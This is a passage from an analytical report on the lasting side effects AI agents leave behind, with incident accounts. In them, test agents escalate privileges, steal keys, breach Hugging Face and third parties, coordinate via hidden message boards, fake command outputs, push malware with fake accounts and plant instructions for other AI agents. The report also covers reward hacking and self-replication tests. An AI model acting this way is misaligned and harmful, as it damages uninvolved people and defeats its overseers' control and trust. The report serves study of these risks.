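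Turning monitoring back on doesn't recover the missing records. Even intact logs may not go back far enough, since organisations commonly keep them for 90 days. If investigators discover an intrusion on day 393, the logs from its first 303 days are gone, including any record of how the intruder got in. Similarly, if monitoring was disabled, there may be no record of what else an agent left behind, so the people cleaning up don't know what to look for.

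### What keeps a leftover going

The five kinds describe what an agent did. Sorting the remaining effects by what sustains them is more useful for predicting what happens after the agent stops.

| Type | What keeps it going | Examples | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert record | Storage | Copied customer data, a file of weights | Deletion or overwriting |
| Standing access | A system that still accepts it | An account, a token, an open firewall | Expiry or revocation |
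| Running process | A working computer | A forgotten script, a test server | A crash, a shutdown or a command to stop |
| Self-maintaining leftover | Its own restarts, repairs or copies | A scheduled job, a program that copies itself | Removal of everything that can bring it back |

One change can belong to more than one type. A file that contains a password is an inert record, but the password also provides standing access. Deleting the file removes the record but not the access, which ends when somebody changes the password. A file of model weights is inert until somebody runs the model, which then becomes a running process. Disabled monitoring may be a changed setting or a process that is no longer running.

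The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested left behind two types of change, endless loops and scheduled jobs. Restarting the machine would normally stop the loops, but a scheduled job normally survives a restart because the schedule is on disk. In one test for *Ring-0 by Default*, a scheduled task remained in place but didn't run when the agent was operating without its interactive interface. Each agent's commands for listing and stopping such tasks were unreliable.

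Two things an agent leaves behind can sustain each other even if each would end on its own. A refresh token that expires after a week without use stays valid if a scheduled job exchanges it every few days. To end this access, somebody has to revoke the token or find and remove the job, because stopping the process once won't stop the next scheduled run.

### Durable, irreversible and harmful

A leftover is durable if it lasts a long time when left alone. A change is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state. The data agent's account is durable because it has no expiry date, but an administrator can remove it in seconds. A process that runs for one minute and deletes the only copy of a database isn't durable, but the deletion is irreversible.

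*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Agents deleted files in 39% of them and leaked secrets such as passwords and keys in 17%. A backup can reverse a deletion, but in the paper's words, "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The owner can change a leaked password to make it useless, but that won't undo anything a thief has already done with it. A leaked medical record is harder to remedy, because the patient can't change their medical history.

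Reversing a change also requires knowing about it. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorization after reading routine content. Within 18 hours, a second agent responsible for oversight removed the main software package and added a rule against such changes. But it missed 107 directories of add-ons and a damaged index that no longer listed the agent's 17 original skills. A full review fixed both after three days. All the damage was reversible, and some lasted longer only because nobody had found it.

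Restoring an agent to a saved checkpoint can itself cause trouble. *Always-On Agents* describes how the restored agent can repeat its work but word its requests slightly differently, so outside services treat them as new. If one of those requests was a payment, the company might pay twice.

Many leftovers are harmless, and some, like the payment agent's repair, are the purpose of the job. An old log file may cost almost nothing to keep, while an unused administrator account may do no damage for years and then let an attacker in. The harm depends on how long the leftover lasts, what somebody could do with it, and how likely they are to do it.

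An agent that leaves nothing behind can still do harm by destroying something its user needed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* attributed 35.6% of its cases to phrases such as "clean up" and "only the final version", which led agents to delete or overwrite source files.

### How leftovers build up

A single forgotten token may not matter much, but a company may run thousands of agents. If agents create leftovers at a steady rate, the number in place at any time settles at

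stock = number created per day × average lifetime in days

With 20 new leftovers a day and an average lifetime of 30 days, the stock is 20 × 30 = 600. If each lasts one day, the stock is 20. The formula works for any mix of lifetimes, as long as the creation rate and average lifetime stay steady for long enough.

The average lifetime can hide large differences between leftovers. Suppose that 90% of the 20 daily leftovers last one day and the other 10% last a year. The average lifetime is then 37.4 days and the stock is 748, of which 730 are long-lived, although agents create only two of those a day. Making agents clean up more of the short-lived ones would hardly change the total. GitGuardian's figures suggest that leaked credentials follow a similar pattern, with some revoked early and most of the others lasting for years.

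The formula also shows how disabling monitoring lets other leftovers accumulate. Suppose that each leftover has a 1 in 30 chance of being removed each day, so it lasts 30 days on average, and that monitoring alerts lead to four-fifths of the removals. If an agent turns the alerts off, the daily chance falls to 1 in 150 and the average lifetime rises to 150 days. At 20 new leftovers a day, the stock climbs from 600 towards 3,000, even though agents are creating leftovers no faster than before. It reaches only about 1,035 after a month, so people watching the total might not see at first how much has changed.

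Leftovers that copy themselves add a second source of new ones. Let c be the average number of copies that each one makes per day, and r the fraction that people or systems remove per day. If no agent creates any more, the expected number after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × (1 + c − r)^t

The number of copies grows whenever the daily copying rate, c, is greater than the daily removal rate, r. With c at 0.10 and r at 0.05, it grows by 5% a day, so 20 copies become about 2,600 in 100 days. If r is 0.12 instead, the number shrinks by 2% a day, and fewer than three of the 20 are likely to remain after 100 days. Neither result depends on the goal of the agent that made the first copy. Even if that agent wanted a spare copy for only an hour and stopped caring when the episode ended at T, the copies continue to multiply as long as c exceeds r.

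Copying can increase the number of leftovers even when it is too slow to keep that number growing. If agents create b new leftovers a day, and each leftover is removed at a daily rate r and copied at a lower daily rate c, the number settles at b/(r − c). With 20 new leftovers a day and r at 1/30, it settles at 600 without copying. If each leftover also makes one copy every 60 days on average, it settles at 1,200.

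Real populations won't follow these formulas exactly. Copies eventually run out of machines they can reach, and a sudden increase may attract attention and raise r. Chance also matters while the numbers are small. In a simple random model with c at twice r, a single copy's line has a 50% chance of dying out, but the chance that the lines of 20 independent copies all die out is about one in a million. If people remove 9,500 of 10,000 copies and then stop paying attention, the remaining 500, growing at 5% a day, would reach 10,000 again in about two months.

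## What OpenAI's test agents left behind in 2026

Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing left notes, accounts, credentials and altered software on shared computers, and later agents found and used many of them. OpenAI published a technical report on these events on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account based on the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

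The agents in the May events were in training, but the July agents were taking tests. A test score isn't used to adjust the model, so for the July agents an episode means one scored attempt at one task.

### Separate sandboxes, one shared service

OpenAI gave each run its own container and meant to keep most agents away from the internet and from each other. Many agents still needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a commercial program that fetches packages from the internet and keeps copies. OpenAI gave many jobs the same Artifactory login. Artifactory stayed up after each run's container was gone, so later agents could find anything an earlier agent had written there.

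Most of the July activity came from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its products use to block hacking. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.

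### From a stray file to a message board

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally wrote a file to Artifactory while trying. Other agents had written files there since at least 20 April, according to OpenAI's table of key events, but this is the first file whose origin the company explains.

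Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doesn't seem to have expected the note to work. OpenAI's shorter account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), quotes reasoning from that day in which an agent considers leaving such a note and adds "but likely no".

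From 13 May, other agents exploring Artifactory found notes like this one and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board that nobody had to maintain. The notes changed what the agents who read them did. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet through Artifactory.

That evening, agents also reached the internet by another route and found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed online. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent used one token to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers. Nineteen minutes later, agents used that relay to install a second relay under a different account. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July attack, and gives no date for the relays' removal.

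Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders responsible for the security response in July did not realize the board existed or understand why it mattered.

### An account, some plugins and the first rebuild

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited a flaw in Artifactory that turned the shared login into administrator rights. One of them then created a persistent Artifactory account. OpenAI mentions one such account in its main text but lists two in its table, nine minutes apart. Later that night, agents began installing plugins (scripts that extend Artifactory), which let agents run commands on the server.

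A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. The account and the plugins stayed in place for eight more days.

On 4 July, agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working, and the staff who investigated the outage found the account, the plugins, unauthorised repositories and changed settings. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it started a new, empty instance, which removed the message board as a side effect. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the route that agents had used to become administrators. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

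Unlike deleting changes one at a time, a rebuild can remove changes that nobody has found. But this rebuild covered only Artifactory, and the new instance still had flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. OpenAI also kept using the research model, which it had trained during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet.

### The second board and a hand-over between agents

The first test runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again.

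The board that most of them came to use began about six hours later, with an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, but had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache and that other agents could see their names. It made a folder whose name was a request for help.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests. To share a file, an agent cut it into fragments and stored each one in the name of a separate folder, so the board soon held about a million entries. By the evening of 9 July, the top-level list alone was 14 megabytes, and some agents began to set up mailbox folders because the full list had become unwieldy.

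About ten hours after the board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the second agent "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of its notes. From these, the second agent learned that PHASEONE10841 had already inspected one piece of source code, and decided to skip that step. It later coordinated the work of hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it.

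The two agents overlapped for several hours, so PHASEONE10841 could still answer questions after the hand-over. Its notes stayed on the board and were usable without its help, so any later agent with the same task could also have started from them.

A background process that an agent had launched also posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, so the agent's container must still have been running. The investigators think it more likely that the transcript is missing its end, but they couldn't rule out that the container kept running after the agent stopped.

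A large share of the board's first users stopped early on 12 July, but the board remained, and a later set of agents rediscovered it after 13 July. These agents adopted a signing method that the earlier ones had developed to prove who wrote each message.

### The altered image and a token for a year

In these tests, an agent has to break into a program running in a separate container, which the testing platform starts from a stored image. On 9 July, agents began trying to replace a trusted image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled. If the platform restarted the container from the cache, it would load the agents' image, and the agent could run any code there and complete its task.

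The agents couldn't choose when a restart would happen, so the substitute had to stay in the cache until one did. Two agents agreed to check each other's images regularly and restore any that were missing or altered, so that the images would survive if either agent crashed or exited. In another team, an image vanished while the agent responsible for it was silent. A teammate announced a countdown, got no objection and uploaded a backup.

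When other agents or their scripts were watching a substitute image, they could restore it if it was deleted. Deleting it once might not have been enough while any of them were still running.

OpenAI found no sign that any job had loaded the image. Wijk and colleagues likewise never saw the agents get Artifactory to serve a substitute instead of the original target.

The same day, agents got Artifactory to issue access tokens that were valid for a year. Agents in these tests ran for a few days at most in the period the investigators studied, so the tokens would have outlasted the agents by many months. The tokens gave only limited access, and later attempts to gain administrator rights failed.

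### Inside Hugging Face

Agents prepared for the attack on Hugging Face by taking over other people's resources. On 9 July, they gained control of a container that a customer of the cloud company Modal was using for a related test, and turned it into a relay. They also found a leaked login for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and kept credentials, stolen data and attack files there until 13 July. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. People had exposed the storage login and the 14 credentials before any of these agents searched for them.

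Early on 11 July, an agent used one of Hugging Face's data services to extract credentials from a production server. It also posted the credentials, and agents in separate tests reused them. That afternoon, an agent ran commands on the server. By 13 July, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process the datasets that users upload.

One agent installed a control script on compromised workers. Every five seconds, the script checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands, ran any it found and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents never had to connect to the workers directly. That evening, an agent in a different test read four of the result files without accessing the workers.

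Over the next day, agents took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases, code repositories, messaging platform and private network. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of servers and created a container with high privileges in another. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents put some of the private data in public places. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Agents also posted stolen server secrets publicly, and agents in separate tests later downloaded and decrypted them.

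About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of them trying to learn how the scorer worked. They included more than 90% of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but don't know. Activity fell sharply, but the credentials still worked. That afternoon, the remaining agents collected more credentials from workers in four cloud regions. Late that evening, agents used a key that an agent had taken more than a day earlier to join Hugging Face's private network.

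Hugging Face ended the break-in on 13 July by cutting off access to its infrastructure. The remaining agents found that their tokens no longer worked, and one posted a notice on the board to tell the others. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quoted the company describing an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system."

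According to Paubox, an email security company that also publishes news, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or software packages. Hugging Face said this before OpenAI published its account of private data copied into public repositories, so the statement can't be assumed to cover that data.

### 19 July: a different model finds the key

As the attack on Hugging Face was ending, agents turned back to Artifactory. On the morning of 13 July, they broke into it through another previously unknown flaw and stole its signing key. Anyone with this key could forge administrator tokens that Artifactory would accept, and could forge another if one was cancelled.

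The agents left the key material in Artifactory's cache, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. Anyone on the internal network could read these files without logging in.

Six days later, agents in a separate test found them. These agents ran on a different model, which was also internal and not intended for release. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

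The later agents needed only files they could read and a server that still accepted the key. They didn't have to remember the earlier agents or share their goals. OpenAI points out that the agents had no need to keep a hidden program running on the server, because fresh credentials were always available. A search for suspicious programs could therefore have missed this way in.

Deleting the files or replacing the key before 19 July would have closed this route, but it might not have kept the agents out. OpenAI didn't fix the flaw behind the original theft until 20 July, so the later agents could perhaps have stolen the key again. The files saved them work, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the agents needed the files to get in.

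The agents' access spread quickly. They became administrators of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment and read 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores them, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created load balancers, which pass internet traffic to servers. These may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

At 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account there. Responders began stopping the agents' ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but the account remained until they deleted it at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours later.

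OpenAI's table also records that servers' storage volumes and groups of containers that agents had created were deleted at 17:11. It doesn't identify who deleted them, but responders hadn't yet begun to stop the runs, so the agents may have done so themselves.

### The clean-up

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. All of this had built up in the two weeks since the first rebuild. OpenAI's table gives a creation time for only one of the accounts.

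| What agents left | Who used it next | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in Artifactory, from 12 May | Other agents, from 13 May | The fresh instance of 6 July |
| Administrator users and plugins, from 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym, until 4 July | OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July |
| The second message board, from 8 July | About 1,200 agents by 13 July, and others later | OpenAI disabled the repositories on 20 July |
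| The altered image, from 9 July | No job, as far as OpenAI found | OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July |
| Control scripts on Hugging Face workers, from 11 July | Agents in several tests | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |
| Private data in public repositories, from 11 July | Agents in separate tests, in some cases | OpenAI gives no date |
| Signing key and forging code, from 13 July | Agents from a different model, on 19 July | OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory on 20 July |

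OpenAI also reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and started a full rebuild of the affected cluster, its database and its storage. This was a much larger job than the 6 July rebuild, which had taken hours. The agents had reached far more systems by then, and a list of known changes could have missed some. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes.

The files in the Organization 1 account were useful evidence. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among them and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. This led the two companies to suspect they were investigating the same incident. If the agents had deleted the files before they stopped, the companies might have taken longer to find the connection. OpenAI copied the files before removing them from public view.

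The models took longer to deal with than the accounts. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used models from the research model's family. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version of a model from that family, which it had found still in use. OpenAI had missed this version even though it owned all the computers involved and knew what it was looking for.

### Tasks with no known solution

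Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from among them. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent with an impossible task could only fail or look for another way to get the reward. That search often led it to Artifactory, one of the few things outside its container that it could reach. PHASEONE10841 got there this way, as did the agents with missing files in May.

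A task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, can't be solved with the intended flaw, while OpenAI counted 198. OpenAI may have counted fewer because its scorer accepted a correct flag no matter how the agent got it, so models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means.

Agents also tend to reason longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board. The 93% figure therefore doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from that of extra reasoning time. Either way, replacing the unsolvable tasks would probably have removed much of the pressure to search for a way around them.

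The agents gained nothing from all this activity. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using. An agent chooses actions based on the results it expects, so a mistaken belief about the scorer can lead to lasting changes just as a real advantage can.

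### What training had rewarded

The research model had also learned some of this behaviour before July. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the library and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, changed a system file to give itself the same rights, altered the time and was also rewarded.

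OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of agents in one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Communication often began when an agent saved a note for its own use in a shared system. Another agent found the note, realised that other agents were present and started to reply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents had permission to work together.

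An agent's behaviour in training could therefore affect later agents in two ways. The agent could leave something in Artifactory for them to find, and a high reward could reinforce the behaviour in the model's weights. The rebuild on 6 July erased the notes but didn't change the weights, which may be why a new board appeared within a day of the tests restarting.

The evidence for the second route is only suggestive. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and some of the increase might have come from a more capable model finding more opportunities. The agents of 8 July also had the same shared service and kind of impossible task as the agents in May, so they might have thought of a message board without help from training.

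### How far the accounts can be checked

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), the first public account, was partly wrong about what the agents were after. It described models intent on taking test solutions from Hugging Face. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read later pointed more to an interest in the scorer, although many agents wanted solutions too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary published the day after the full report of the same name, repeats the report's main figures. The summary carried no corrections as of 9 September.

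The outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. To test how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

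The agents also interfered with some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, they made a command appear to return something other than its real output. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful fake would have been harder to spot. Agents had also gained administrator access to the systems that ran the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so they could have altered it first. The investigators consider this unlikely, because they saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed.

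OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of the notes in May, most of the events in June and the reuse of the signing key on 19 July, though it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

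## Other incidents and controlled tests

OpenAI's agents mostly left things on a server that many runs shared. Agents that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in 2026 had access to the public internet instead, and some of them used it to create accounts, steal credentials and publish malicious code. An episode in these tests was one scored attempt at one task, as in OpenAI's July tests.

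### Attacks on the wrong companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its old test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 runs, in which a Claude model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional network and ended up inside a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests.

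In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real website and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Inside its fictional network, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for employees to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. If the agent published malware under that name, its target would install it. The agent spent most of its run trying to open a PyPI account, which required an email address. To get an email address it needed a phone number, so it tried to get money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked.

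PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour, but 15 real machines had already run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that test new packages in sandboxes. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter a live database. The run timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

The first package was probably gone by then, so it wasn't a leftover. But the agent had sent the stolen credentials to a collection point it had set up, and removing the package or ending the run would not have stopped them from working.

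In the third incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the task was finished. The agent looked for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into an unrelated company's application, where it downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script. Later it recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack, which was the right decision but did not in itself remove the script.

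When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target. The original agent had no such command, and its search for another way to finish resembles what OpenAI's agents did with impossible tasks.

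Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. The models used the script, the package and the stolen credentials against the wrong targets while trying to get a flag.

In July, the company mostly blamed the faulty set-up. In its September assessment, it also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then decided that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. An agent that believes the internet is part of an exercise has little reason to clean up there, since it may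 expect the organisers to switch everything off.

By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected companies, and neither had noticed the break-ins. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task. Any access it gained could have lasted seven months before anyone knew to look for it.

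### GitHub as a meeting place

From 25 to 28 July, AISI had agents attack simulated networks and deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

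In the most serious case, Mythos 5 found a public project on the code-sharing website GitHub and wrongly concluded that its target used the project. It submitted a malicious change and used a second false identity to vouch for it. The agent also emailed the project's maintainers and hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report. It then posted a fake automated message for the next AI agent to read, claiming that the change had been approved and was ready to merge. AISI's timeline of the attack, reproduced by software developer Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours.

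An outside GitHub user became suspicious and ran the code in an isolated container. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, Mythos 5 briefly had full control of the container, looked around, tried to set up lasting access and watched for GitHub credentials, but recovered nothing. It then rewrote parts of the record of its change and described the malware as an accidental leftover from development. SC Media reported that the user began to doubt his finding after both fake accounts argued with him. He tested the code again, and one of the project's developers closed the request. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent kept attacking until it used up its text allowance.

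AISI noticed because the agent had sent traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but what the agents had put on GitHub was still there, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in a separate run, Mythos 5 published the login to its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the same test could use it, and later added written instructions. One run created 145 GitHub repositories and 33 software releases, according to Chaos Labs. AISI confirmed that later agents found and used the accounts and files. Agents can share material through any website where they can post and read, so none of them needed a private server like OpenAI's.

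Some of the tests were also faulty because AISI's instructions prohibited the agent from using the network it needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. But the fault can't explain all the unauthorised actions, since AISI also saw some in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

### Agents with ordinary tasks

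Anthropic and AISI had both told their agents to break into something. Two other cases began with more ordinary work.

Wang and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a coding agent called ROME by reinforcement learning and described the project in *Let It Flow*. During training, the company's cloud firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Without being asked to, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside a network that lets an outside computer send commands back in, and had used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

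The team called these actions side effects of training an agent to use tools. A tunnel might help an agent fetch a missing file, but it is hard to see how mining would raise its grade on a coding task. Without the full records, outsiders can't tell whether the agent was pursuing reward, exploring at random or repeating something from its training data. The tunnel and the mining were both running processes, so a restart would normally have ended them.

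The other case comes from the trial in Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*. A researcher emailed a secret to somebody else's agent, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it tried to comply by resetting its whole local email setup. This did lasting damage, because the owner lost a working mail system, and the message still remained on the email provider's server.

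In another test from the same trial, researchers asked two agents to relay each other's messages. The request had no end point, and the exchange went on for more than a week. Neither case involved hacking, a missing safeguard or a score that gave the agents a reason to cheat.

### Copies that keep running

A model that can copy itself and keep the copies running could leave the most lasting effects. AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the skills this requires: getting money and computers, copying out the model's weights, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On only the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in 9 groups.

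Ten attempts make this an easy standard. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^10

This exceeds one half once p is above about 0.067, so an agent that fails 14 times out of 15 roughly meets the standard. A real copy would also need every stage to work in sequence. If each of four stages succeeds half the time, a single attempt at the whole chain succeeds about 6% of the time.

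In early 2025, the models could rent cloud computers and get past simple security to copy weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The best models are now far more capable, so these results are a minimum for what current agents can do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that two newer models scored above 60% on its replication tests.

An agent's success at copying itself depends heavily on how much help it gets. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that two openly available models made a running copy of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The researchers had told the models to replicate, and the weights were already on the same machine, so the models did not have to steal the weights or find a computer. Those are the steps at which a company's security would usually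 stop an agent. The experiment also did not test whether an agent would try this without being told to.

### Rerunning the attacks

A single transcript isn't enough to tell whether an agent's behaviour was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore returned to the GitHub attack at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the internet.

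Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every trial. When the researchers stopped it and asked about the attack, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. They then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out the attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where they would call the attack harmful if asked. Other models also carried out the same kind of attack in some of the 100 new simulated scenarios the team built.

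Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI run suggest that an agent's recent actions can weaken the effect of its instructions. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. An instruction to clean up might lose its effect in the same way over a run of many hours, though Anthropic didn't test that.

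Newer models behave better in tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum notes that Anthropic suggests better training explains the general improvement, while AISI can't rule out that newer models behave well because they recognise they are being tested. If they do, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

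Simulations also don't show what an agent would leave behind, because they end once the researchers have seen whether the model attacks, and the simulated accounts and files disappear with them. The benchmarks that do inspect the end state, such as *InfraBench* with its cleanup checks, use routine repair jobs. A test that let an agent finish a long and tempting task and then listed everything it had left would come closer to measuring the problem.

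### How much the rates can show

AISI's incident is the only one of these with a usable total for calculating a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions, and the remaining figures can be calculated from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
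| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

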